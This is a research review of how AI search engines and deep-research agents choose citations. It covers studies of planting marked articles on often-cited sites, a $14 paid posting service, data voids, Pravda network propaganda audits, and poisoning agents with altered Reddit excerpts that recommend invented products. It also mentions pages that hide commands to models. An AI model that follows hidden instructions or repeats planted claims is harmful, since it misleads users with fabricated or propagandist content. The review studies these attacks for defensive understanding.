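Each effect is reported as odds. Odds of 4 mean that, for a typical pair, the model cites the favored version first four times as often as the other, or 80% of the time. Relevance and position had the largest effects across the models. In every model, the odds were at least 221 for an on-topic page over an off-topic one and at least 1,795 for the first position over the second. At odds this high, the model almost always cited the favored version first, so the exact values matter little.

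The relevance test was easy because the off-topic version discussed different products. It shows that models avoid irrelevant pages, but not how well they distinguish between two relevant ones. In a harder test, one version lacked key terms from the query, and the odds in favor of the version that had them were between 6 and 40. Vishwakarma and colleagues also count a stated price and a recent date among the decisive factors, which they say have odds above 100 in all six models. However, their table shows odds as low as 6 for price and 14 for date.

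Signs of credibility had mixed effects. All six models tended to choose claims with evidence over claims without it, and consistent pages over self-contradictory ones. But the odds in favor of the consistent page were only 1.7 to 4.1, so the models still often chose the self-contradictory one. A neutral tone had no reliable advantage over a promotional one in most models.

Confident wording beat hedged wording, with odds from 2.7 to 754. That could put careful sources at a disadvantage, since a health agency may have good reason to write that magnesium "may" help. However, the hedging in the published example is exaggerated, with a vacuum cleaner that "might possibly deliver cleaning with what could be around 30,000 Pa suction". The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary scientific caution makes a page less likely to be cited.

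Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, studied why a model doesn't cite some of the pages retrieved for a query. They compared 949 pairs of pages, each pair retrieved for the same query, with one page cited and the other not. A language model then diagnosed why each uncited page had failed. In 65.5% of the pairs, the uncited page lacked the information needed to answer the query, such as a page on British tax dates retrieved for a question about American ones. Another 23.6% of the uncited pages had technical problems, such as text the system couldn't extract, and 5.4% presented the right information badly.

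The remaining 5.5% failed for reasons outside the page, including cases where the model preferred a more authoritative source. That share may be too low, because the diagnosis stopped at the first problem and checked for authority last. The labels are also imperfect, as human annotators agreed with them on 84% of a sample of 100 pairs. Still, if most ignored pages don't answer the question, credibility has little chance to affect the choice.

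### What decides citations in commercial systems

In the editing experiments, researchers supplied the pages or built the search system themselves. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, studied commercial systems instead. From June to September 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about home internet and business software every day. They used small versions of the models through the companies' programming interfaces and collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations.

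One study compared pages within the same website, because popular sites get more citations for reasons unrelated to any one page. This removed the apparent benefit of several common GEO practices. In the home-internet data, pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations than other pages when all sites were pooled, because sites that get many citations use such blocks more often. Within a site, pages with these blocks had 3.4% fewer citations, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Author information, which health checklists treat as a sign of credibility, showed the same pattern. Pages with it had 14.9% more citations across sites but 4.6% fewer within them, and the within-site difference was again not significant.

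Among pages of the same site, a page whose best paragraph matched the questions one standard deviation more closely had 15.5% more citations. But all the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same site.

To see the retrieval step, Chen and Koudas sent the home-internet questions again through the interfaces, which show ChatGPT's searches and the ranked pages they return. ChatGPT cited only pages that its searches had returned. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. How often and how high a page appeared in these searches explained 32% of the variation in citations within sites.

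Retrieval therefore explains far more of the variation than the page features do, although about two-thirds remains unexplained. How well a page's text matched the query explained little of its search ranking, so the ranking must depend on signals that Chen and Koudas couldn't observe, possibly including credibility.

Some of the ranking's apparent influence comes from the order in which the model reads the pages. Chen and Koudas gave the models eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated the order. The model behind ChatGPT cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited it in 57% to 59% of answers wherever it appeared. So position matters a lot for some models, but the near-total dominance Vishwakarma and colleagues found with two sources isn't universal.

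Familiar websites were also more likely to be cited. Chen and Koudas asked the model behind ChatGPT, without search, which websites it would recommend for each question. At the same search rank, the websites it named had 1.6 times the odds of being cited compared with those it didn't name. A well-known site may be more reliable than an obscure one, but a large advertising budget can also make a site well known.

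### Do models take credibility into account?

In an early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested how models choose between sources that disagree. They collected disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and found web passages supporting each answer. They gave a model one passage from each side and recorded which one its answer followed. A passage's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the model's answer agreed with it.

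The team then edited passages to see what raised their win rates. As a baseline, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this baseline, adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or made a passage less convincing. Adding an opening line saying the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Wan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on relevance and were largely unaffected by features that people use to judge credibility.

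These findings come from models available in 2023, including LLaMA-2 Chat, GPT-4 and Claude Instant. GPT-4 was a partial exception, since relevance correlated strongly with win rates for all the other models. The passages came without web addresses, publisher names or dates, so the models couldn't distinguish a health agency from a supplement shop unless the text revealed the difference. The experiment therefore tested the effect of credible-sounding writing more than the effect of a credible source.

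*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports a newer test in which 13 models chose between conflicting pieces of information with labeled sources. The models generally preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals. Eleven of the 13 ranked both governments and newspapers above both ordinary people and social media users. So models can use a source's identity when it is labeled. But they also preferred information with a named source to information without one, which gives publishers a reason to attach a name to any claim.

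In the experiments by Chen and Koudas, publisher names made much less difference. They gave each model five products with an independent excerpt about each and asked it to pick the top three. For ChatGPT's and Gemini's models, revealing the publishers changed a product's chance of selection only 1.3 and 1.6 times as much, respectively, as repeating the same prompt did. Revealing the brands changed it 2.1 and 3.3 times as much. One possible reason is that the excerpts described different products and didn't contradict each other, so the models had less need to decide which source to trust. Many searches are like this, which would limit how often a preference for official sources matters.

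### Winning citations without better evidence

Most of the features that help a page get cited have nothing to do with whether it is true. The magnesium seller can repeat the question in a heading, answer it in the first line, state a price and update the date without checking a single fact. These changes can make a page more useful, for example to a reader who wants to know the price, but they help an inaccurate page get cited as much as an accurate one.

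Added statistics, quotations and references are more troublesome because people take them as signs of research. In an example from Aggarwal and colleagues about whether robots should replace human workers, the rewritten page gained a claim of "a staggering 70% increase" in robotic involvement over the last decade, and its visibility rose by 65.5%. In another, a sentence about Swiss chocolate gained a reference to a survey by an "International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and visibility rose by 132.4%. Martinez notes that the experiment had no strong requirement that such additions be true.

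Later GEO tools try to rule out fabrication. The prompts in *AgenticGEO* (2026) tell a model to add quotations to "increase perceived authority", but not to invent any. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) warns that people could misuse its methods by fabricating citations, and its prompts forbid made-up quotations, sources and numbers. These instructions don't guarantee that a model won't invent evidence. The goal is also still often to look credible. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies GEO methods by the signals they target, including "apparent support" for a claim and the expertise a source conveys.

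*Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) proposes a way to measure the damage. A language model compares each page with its rewritten version, counts the unsupported claims and rates their severity from 1 to 5. The cost is then:

cost = (share of rewrites with unsupported claims) × (their average severity − 1) ÷ 4

In a hypothetical case where 30% of rewrites contained unsupported claims with an average severity of 3, the measure would be 0.15 (0.3 × 2 ÷ 4). If the average severity were 1, it would be zero however common the claims were, so the measure ignores minor fabrications even when there are many.

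It isn't clear whether imitating credibility helps a page. Adding statistics raised a page's share of the answer by 31% in the original experiment. But in the test by Puerto and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini cited pages with added statistics 0.8 places later on debate questions, and Kim and colleagues found a small drop in the citation rate. Adding a number takes little effort, so publishers may try it even if it rarely works.

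### Where optimization becomes manipulation

Honest and dishonest publishers can have the same goal and use the same techniques, so Martinez proposes judging the edit itself. An edit must pass four tests: the facts and their qualifications remain true, the evidence is genuine, the page contains no hidden instructions to the model, and the publisher discloses its commercial interest and treats competitors fairly.

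Suppose the magnesium seller's blog accurately summarizes the research near the bottom of the page: "small studies suggest magnesium may help some people fall asleep faster". An honest edit moves this sentence to the top, correctly reports the result of a real trial and links to it, and states that the company sells magnesium. A dishonest edit shortens the sentence to "magnesium helps you fall asleep faster" and adds an invented survey in which 87% of users slept better. It also presents the page as an independent review and hides a line telling AI systems to recommend the company's brand.

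| Test | Honest edit | Dishonest edit |
|---|---|---|
| Facts preserved | Keeps "small studies", "may" and "some people" | Turns a tentative finding into a general claim |
| Evidence authentic | Reports a real trial correctly | Invents a survey |
| No hidden instructions | Addresses only the reader | Hides a command to the model |
| Interest disclosed | Says that the company sells magnesium | Poses as an independent reviewer |

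Without the hidden line, the second edit would get past a filter that checks only for hidden commands, but it would still be dishonest because it would fail the other three tests. To catch the remaining problems, someone would have to compare the page with its earlier version, look for the survey and find out who owns the site.

The tests also apply only to the edit, not to the whole page. The honest version is still a seller's account of its own product, and putting the answer first may help it get cited instead of a health agency.

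## Can someone plant a page and get it cited?

Someone who wants to influence AI answers can publish a new page for the purpose, known as a planted page, or add a comment to a page that research agents already use. In tests from 2026, planted pages about invented things often got into AI answers within days. Planted pages on a question many others had already written about got in much less often, and their claims almost never appeared in the answers.

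### Getting past the search step

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr made an early attempt in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024). They put up web pages listing fictitious cameras, added text designed to sway the model, and asked Bing's AI search to recommend a camera. Bing recommended their fictitious camera slightly more often than real ones from Nikon or Fujifilm. But like the early GEO experiments, theirs did not test retrieval, because the engine was already reading the planted pages.

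In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone could get cited by AI search simply by posting on sites it already cites. The test covered the whole path from publication to citation. Some of the same researchers had earlier studied attackers who instead build their own websites and promote them with black-hat SEO, meaning ranking tricks that break search engines' rules (*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines Against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026).

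The team first had to identify those sites. In March 2026, they put 120 questions, about half in Chinese and half in English, to ten platforms: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese services (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao). The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. The 20 most-cited domains accounted for 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of Wenxin's, with the other platforms in between.

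Of the ten domains each platform cited most, an average of eight let ordinary people publish. A stranger could therefore put a page on the same domain as a cited page, though ordinary people may not have written the cited pages themselves.

In April, the team tested how hard that would be by trying to open three accounts on each of 22 sites and publish up to 20 harmless posts per account. Both steps were at most moderately difficult on 15 of the sites, and 18 of the 22 put posts online within minutes or with no visible delay. Other sites had stricter controls. Reddit required new users to build up a reputation and was strict about deleting posts, while Yahoo accepted articles only from partner media.

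AI companies choose which sites to cite, but other companies decide who can post on those sites. A site's moderators may have no reason to remove a harmless-looking post about a keyboard, even if an AI system later presents it as evidence.

### Twenty-seven marked articles

The main experiment also took place in April 2026. The team published 27 articles, one on each of three topics on each of nine sites:

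- an invented concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which supposedly reduces the formation of bubbles in fuel tanks in near-weightlessness
- an opinion question, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years
- an invented product, a split ergonomic keyboard

Every article contained markers, made-up names or figures used to trace answers back to it, such as the claim that the protocol reduced bubble formation by 94.7%. The team first checked that the markers didn't appear in AI answers or web searches, so an answer that later contained one had almost certainly drawn on the planted articles. They then asked every platform five questions about each topic every day for a week.

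Eight of the ten platforms cited an article about the invented concept within that week. Of the 1,004 answers on the three topics, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a marker.

Liu, Hong and colleagues also report much higher rates, such as 62.9% for the invented concept. These rates exclude platforms that never cited an article, and count only the answers a platform gave from the day it first cited an article on that topic. For example, if a platform gives five answers a day for a week and cites the article only on the last day, in all five answers, it has cited the article in 14% of its 35 answers but in 100% of the answers counted. Yuanbao's reported rate of 100% for the invented concept rests on just five answers. The higher rates measure how often a page appears once a platform has started citing it, while the 17.5% also includes the time before that and the platforms that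 never cited it.

The team reports how many answers cited an article on each topic, which allows a rough breakdown of the 17.5%. The last column in the table assumes that the 1,004 answers were split evenly among the three topics.

| Topic | Platforms that cited an article | Answers that cited one | Rate after first citation | Approximate rate in all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 129 | 63% | 39% |
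| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 31 | 36% | 9% |
| Opinion question | 3 of 10 | 16 | 19% | 5% |

Platforms also differed in how much they took from an article they cited. After first citing an article about the invented concept, Doubao repeated a marker in 66% of its answers and Grok in 53%. Perplexity cited an article in 13 of its 35 answers but never repeated a marker, and Google's AI search repeated one in two of 33 answers. Markers are an imperfect measure of influence or endorsement, because an answer could use an article's less distinctive claims without repeating a marker, or repeat a figure while questioning it.

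Each kind of topic had only one example, so the team ran a second test with ten more invented subjects, including a bookstore, a toy and a late-night soymilk stall. They published three articles on each, using the sites that had worked best in the first experiment. Over a week, platforms cited a planted article in 32.4% of 2,100 answers and repeated a marker in 28.8%. These rates cover all answers, including those before the first citation, so they are comparable with the earlier 17.5% and 7.5%. They are higher partly because every subject was invented and partly because the team already knew which sites worked.

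The platforms cited articles on nine of the ten subjects, at rates of up to 58.1% for a single subject. None cited an article on the tenth, an invented aroma storage box. The team thinks the platforms misread the box's name or rewrote it when they searched. DeepSeek didn't cite an article on any of the ten subjects.

Deleting a planted page doesn't immediately remove it from AI answers. The team left the 27 articles online for 11 days, then deleted them and kept asking questions for four more days. Citations fell, but at the end Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the invented concept, so a reader who tried to check those answers would have found a dead link.

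### Why the site matters

To test whether the choice of site matters, the team wrote a pair of articles about each of five little-known travel destinations. They published one article from each pair on a site that AI search often cites and the other on a site it rarely or never cites. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in AI answers first.

The team then added more articles on the rarely cited sites to see how many it would take to catch up. In the best case, it took 20. In the worst case, a self-hosted WordPress site, no platform cited any of the 40 articles within a week.

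Tone may have contributed to this result. The two articles in each pair took opposite views of the destination, and the paper says the team balanced these views between the sites. But among the articles summarized in its appendix, all five on often-cited sites are favorable, mentioning cheap meals and photogenic views, while all five on the other sites are critical, mentioning pollution and hidden costs. AI search may be more likely to use a favorable article when someone asks about visiting a place. Still, tone alone seems unlikely to explain why 40 articles on one site got no citations.

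Publishing more articles on an often-cited site seemed to bring more citations, but with diminishing returns. The team gave six invented products between one and 20 articles each on the Chinese portal Sohu. The product with one article got 24 citations, and the product with 20 got 128, about five times as many. Because the team tested each quantity on a different product, the products themselves may explain some of the difference.

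### A $14 purchase

Companies already sell this kind of publishing. Liu, Hong and colleagues found 13 GEO providers that advertised more visibility in AI answers, some of which offered to post content across many sites for the client. Among the English-language providers that listed a price, entry prices ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month. The providers' claims about their results are advertising, so the team bought one vendor's service to test it.

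The team posed as researchers who wanted more attention for a publication about an imaging technique, which they had made up. They paid a vendor $14 at 18:16. By 18:44, the vendor had published 13 posts on five Chinese sites, using accounts that had posted about unrelated commercial subjects. At 19:44, 88 minutes after the payment, Doubao cited one of the posts in an answer that also contained the team's markers.

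This was a single purchase, and the team confirmed a citation on only one platform. The technique's name didn't appear on the web before the purchase, so the vendor's posts had no competition. The purchase shows that planting a page can be cheap and fast under favorable conditions, but $14 might not be enough to get a magnesium seller into answers about sleep, which many established health sites already cover. The team avoided health, finance and politics in all its experiments, so its success rates may not apply to those subjects.

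### The hot-dog champion

The BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain planted a page without using a vendor or an often-cited site. Germain writes in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that the test took 20 minutes, and that ChatGPT and Google's AI then told people Germain could eat more hot dogs than any other tech journalist. The source was "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", an article on Germain's personal website. Germain told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that the site gets little traffic and that the article based its ranking on a supposed contest in South Dakota.

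Germain's success seems to conflict with the 40 uncited articles on the WordPress site. Germain's site may already have had a record with search engines, while the WordPress site had no history of citations. The questions also differed. People had written a little about the travel destinations before, but they had little reason to rank journalists by how many hot dogs they can eat. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data on searches for the topic showed a flat line, which made it easy to dominate. Germain's test is one anecdote, so it can't show how often a personal site would succeed.

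### Data voids

Data voids are search queries for which little reliable material exists. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described them in ordinary search engines in a 2019 report, *Data Voids*. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to chatbots that search the web. When good sources are missing, a chatbot may rely on whatever its search returns, including pages that would not rank highly if better ones existed.

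A planted page is more likely to be cited in a data void, where it has few competing pages. The search is more likely to retrieve it, and the model then has few other pages to cite. The answer may also give no sign of disagreement, because nobody has had a reason to write a rebuttal.

Someone can create a data void by inventing a new term. Suppose the magnesium seller calls its product "slow-wave magnesium" and prints the name on every bottle. When a customer asks an AI search engine whether magnesium helps with sleep, the seller's blog competes with health agencies and hospitals. But if the customer asks about slow-wave magnesium instead, the seller may have written every page that uses the term. The seller has to get people to use the name first, though, because nobody will find the planted pages unless they search for it.

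Data voids are a good explanation for most of the Fudan results. Before the experiment, nobody had written about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, so the team's articles were the only pages that could answer a question about it. The articles about junior programmers had to compete with years of commentary. They still got 16 citations, so a planted page can be cited without a data void, but their markers appeared in only three answers.

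Only three platforms cited the articles about the invented keyboard, although it was just as new as the protocol. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. The questions about the protocol started by asking what it was, while those about the keyboard asked whether it suited a certain use, how it compared with others and whether to buy it. A platform could answer the keyboard questions by searching for ergonomic keyboards in general, which many pages cover. The data void therefore depends on the query the platform sends, not on whether the product is new. The failure of the aroma storage box fits this explanation, since the platforms appear to have searched for something else.

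Qwen doesn't fit the pattern. It never cited the articles about the invented concept, where they had no competition, but did cite those about the keyboard and the programmers. Liu, Hong and colleagues also caution that novelty, competition and the type of question changed together in their main experiment, so they can't attribute the differences to a single cause. Separating these factors would require asking the same types of questions about invented and familiar subjects.

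### Two audits of the Pravda network

A dispute over Russian propaganda centers on the same question about data voids. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts in dozens of languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month. Because so few people read the articles, some researchers believe they are really meant for AI systems. These researchers call the tactic LLM grooming, which means flooding the web with content so that large language models repeat it.

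NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) gave the theory wide attention. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It used three prompts for each claim: a neutral question ("innocent"), a question that treated the claim as true ("leading"), and a request meant to elicit misinformation ("malign"). The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no clear response in 18%.

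In their own test, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on April 22, 2025. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three were about widely debunked claims, such as the claim that NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and five were about obscure claims found only in Pravda stories. They asked each chatbot every question eight times, four times from Britain and four from Switzerland. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim.

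| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 claims, each with a neutral, leading and malign prompt | 13 neutral yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Linked to the Pravda network | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The two audits differ mainly in how often chatbots repeated false claims, and much less in how often they linked to Pravda. The link rates are even closer without the three widely debunked claims, which never led to a Pravda link. On the other ten questions, which covered more obscure claims, 34 of 320 answers (10.6%) linked to the network, compared with 12.4% in NewsGuard's audit.

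### Why the rates differ

Much of that gap probably comes from the prompts. NewsGuard wrote a third of its prompts to produce misinformation, and Alyukov and colleagues used none of that kind. *Fact check* (Walter and Muros, 2025), an article for the German broadcaster DW, reports an unpublished NewsGuard figure of about 16% wrong answers for neutral and leading prompts.

It isn't clear what the 16% is a share of. If it refers to the 300 answers to neutral and leading prompts, the chatbots repeated the claims in about 48 of them (16%) and in 103 of the 150 answers to malign prompts (69%). If it refers to all 450 answers, they repeated the claims in 72 answers to neutral and leading prompts (24%) and 79 answers to malign ones (53%). Either way, malign prompts produced more than half of the false answers. But even 16% is about three times the 5% in the other audit, so malign prompts don't explain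 the whole gap.

Leading prompts may explain some of the rest. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that the Ukrainian president had blocked Donald Trump's social network. He hadn't, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, which makes it easier for a chatbot to answer no.

The audits also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a caveat urging caution. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim. They found ten answers that rejected a claim but listed Pravda among "conflicting reports", and NewsGuard might have counted some of those as misinformation. They accuse NewsGuard of confusing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules don't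 fully support that accusation, because they put clear refutations in a separate category. Their complaint that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts is stronger, because others can't repeat the audit exactly without them.

Timing could matter too, because Alyukov and colleagues ran their test nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report on March 6. Some of NewsGuard's claims dated from February, so they were still new during its audit. By late April, fact-checks and coverage of the report itself may have filled some of the data voids. Walter and Muros note that chatbots are more likely to get a false story wrong while it is new and spreading quickly.

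Results varied widely by chatbot and question, which neither overall average shows. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, Copilot produced 28 of the 34 Pravda links, Grok produced the other six, and ChatGPT and Gemini produced none. On three of the 13 questions, including one about NATO facilities in Odesa, Copilot linked to the network all eight times.

### Manipulation or missing information?

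Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the links came from data voids, not successful grooming. They reason that grooming should produce Pravda links on many kinds of questions, but the links appeared only on narrow claims that mainstream media had hardly covered. They also argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, while Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not others have covered the subject.

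Their findings support the role of data voids but don't rule out manipulation. A data void explains why a search finds a Pravda page, but not why the page exists. Many of the claims in these tests describe invented events, which newspapers had no earlier reason to cover. This lack of coverage creates a data void, as it did for the Cactus Gravity Protocol. A network that publishes millions of articles can fill many data voids without choosing them one by one. An article on the security site Lawfare argues that disinformation exploits data voids this way once a false story has spread through enough fringe outlets. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but don't think one did here.

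If the main problem is missing information, news organizations could help by publishing reliable pages on neglected subjects, as Alyukov and colleagues recommend. If it is deliberate flooding, search companies would also need to find and exclude the sites involved. Both measures could be useful, because a flood of articles works best where reliable pages are missing.

Data voids also don't explain most of the false answers in the study. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, only four used a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the 21 but never linked to the network. Its false answers may have come from other websites, from its training data, or from guessing. Checking for Pravda links would have missed most of the errors, and most of the Pravda links appeared in answers that rejected the claim.

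The word "grooming" also covers two mechanisms. A planted page can reach a chatbot through a live search, or it can become part of the text used to train a later model. A link in a chatbot's answer is evidence only of the first. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked for Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training data. It found that the archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

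That is still a tiny part of an archive with billions of pages, and developers filter the archive before they train on it. The lab tested whether Meta's large model Llama 3.1 would complete articles from other propaganda sources when given the opening sentence. The model reproduced one article from the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word, but nothing from a Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. The lab couldn't run a meaningful test for Pravda because most of its articles are newer than the model's training data, so it is unknown whether the network has influenced any model through training.

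### Tests in 2026

The Global Disinformation Index tested data voids in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by asking two models with web search, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

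These figures include answers that named the source and warned the reader about it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 48%. That is about 20% of all Claude's answers (0.70 × 0.28) and 34% of Mistral's (0.71 × 0.48). When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral gave eight different answers to the same question. In some it stated as fact that Russia had taken the village, and in others it reported finding no evidence of this.

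The rates are much higher than the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found, even though the models are newer. This is probably because GDI asked only about data voids. Its results therefore show how these models handle a data void once a user runs into one, not how often users run into them. This also fits Vykopal and colleagues' finding that citations of disinformation sites cluster in chats about the war in Ukraine.

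The British think tank Demos studied another Russian operation in *GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine, 2026). Demos took 50 narratives from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under EU and US sanctions (Euronews, 2026). The study collected 3,000 answers from five models (Miller, *AI Manipulation*). The Latvian news site Lasi.lv (*Pētījums*) reports that 16.6% of answers used the group's material in a way that could help spread propaganda, for example by repeating it uncritically. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without saying that the information came from a sanctioned source, and 52% rejected the claims. One of the models was GPT-4.1 Mini. OpenAI responded that it had retired the version tested, which had been available only to developers and not in ChatGPT.

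Two tests by news organizations were more reassuring. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test using 30 questions, which NPR and NewsGuard based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", although NPR advises more caution with the AI summaries above search results. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR found chatbots citing the Pravda network in only two of 30 queries.

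All these tests used questions that researchers or journalists had chosen, so none shows how often ordinary users receive planted information. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 20% of its answers in data voids and never does so elsewhere. It would give one false answer in 5,000 if one question in 1,000 fell into a data void, but one in 100 if one question in 20 did. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregate data on how people use their chatbots, which could help narrow that range.

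## Does drawing on many sources protect a report?

Deep research agents may cite dozens of pages in a report, but the good pages can outweigh a bad one only if they address the same claim and the searches return a varied set of pages. In a 2026 test of three agents, the searches kept returning the same pages, and a single altered page often got an invented product into the report.

### The same pages keep coming back

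In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) put 176 questions to the open-source agents STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions covered 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software, cryptocurrency and how to cancel a subscription. User-generated content made up 17% of the URLs that Co-STORM retrieved, 19% for STORM and 23% for OmniThink. More than half of it came from Reddit.

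The team measured how often a page comes back with a score they call recurrence. For a set of related questions:

recurrence = questions for which the agent retrieves the page ÷ all questions in the set

A page that an agent retrieves for 6 of 11 questions has a recurrence of 55%. One YouTube video reached the maximum of 100% when OmniThink retrieved it for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners. For each agent, at least ten of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that the agent retrieved for two or more questions.

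However, the questions within a topic were very similar. All 11 vacuum questions were versions of one question, so the score mostly shows that rewording a question doesn't reliably lead an agent to new pages.

AI search often cites different pages when a question is repeated, but a few pages appear in most runs, as Jiang and colleagues found with ChatGPT. Someone who wants to influence the answers can do so through just one of those pages.

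### One altered page

Zhang and colleagues then simulated someone adding a line to such a page. For each agent and topic, they chose the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often. Whenever that page came up in a search, their software added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to the excerpt the agent received.

A run counts as an exposure if the agent receives the altered excerpt, and as a mention if the report names the invented product. No report named it without an exposure, so:

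Pr(mention) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(mention given exposure)

| Agent | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The middle column shows the paper's best-known result, 38% to 51%. The abstract describes this as the share of all reports that cite the planted text, but the introduction limits it to runs in which the altered excerpt was retrieved, and the results table confirms the introduction's description. Search Engine Journal also used the narrower description when it covered an earlier draft. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the invented product. Separately, 34% to 61% of all reports cited the altered page, some without naming the product.

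### Why the other sources don't outweigh it

The added words made up only about 0.1% of the text Co-STORM retrieved, yet half of its exposed reports named the product. They made up 3.1% of the text OmniThink retrieved, and a smaller share of its exposed reports named it. The team also gave the agents full Reddit threads instead of excerpts and made a longer addition to up to three threads per topic. This addition made up at most 4% of the retrieved text, and 30% to 53% of exposed reports still named the product.

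Searching more widely didn't help either. STORM retrieved the most pages per question (about 28, compared with 12 or 13 for Co-STORM and six for OmniThink) and had the highest exposure and the most mentions. Three agents are too few to establish a rule, but more searches give an agent more chances to find the altered page.

The kind of question probably matters too. A report on where to eat lists several restaurants, and each one needs only a single source, so using more sources can lengthen the list without providing a check on each entry. In one example, Co-STORM was asked about Mexican food near Austin and recommended an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, along with real ones that had their own citations. It cited the altered Reddit thread for Sol Azteca, and as in other data voids, no page contradicted the recommendation.

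An invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of exposed reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models are more skeptical of an unknown cryptocurrency, although each rate is based on few runs.

### Supplements, and the limits of the simulation

After the first draft came out, moderators of a forum about medical supplements said people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through its threads. In response, the team ran a second test, only on Co-STORM, using 460 questions adapted from posts about compounds with little authoritative evidence. The altered text reached the agent in 99 runs (21.5%), and 46 reports (10%) named a compound that doesn't exist.

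When Co-STORM was exposed to the page, the compound appeared in 46.5% of its reports, close to the 50.6% in the main test. The overall rate was therefore lower almost entirely because exposure was lower. These questions were more varied, so Co-STORM retrieved the same page less often. Variety among the retrieved pages offers some protection, but retrieving more pages doesn't guarantee variety.

Several features of the simulation could make the rates too high. The team picked topics where user-generated pages were likely to appear, and chose the pages from what the agents retrieved for these same questions. An outsider would have to guess which pages to use from ordinary searches. On the live web, moderators might delete the text, or the search engine might not pick it up. All three agents also used GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model.

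The commercial products were outside the attack test. Zhang and colleagues could not alter what OpenAI's and Google's research agents retrieve without posting false material on the live web, which they considered unethical. They measured only which pages these agents cite. User-generated content made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations but only three of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 (0.4%). Gemini also cited 102 user-generated pages for more than one question on the same topic, so it shares the habit that the attack depends on. Whether it would repeat planted text is unknown. (Blocking user-generated sites does stop this attack, at some cost to the reports.)

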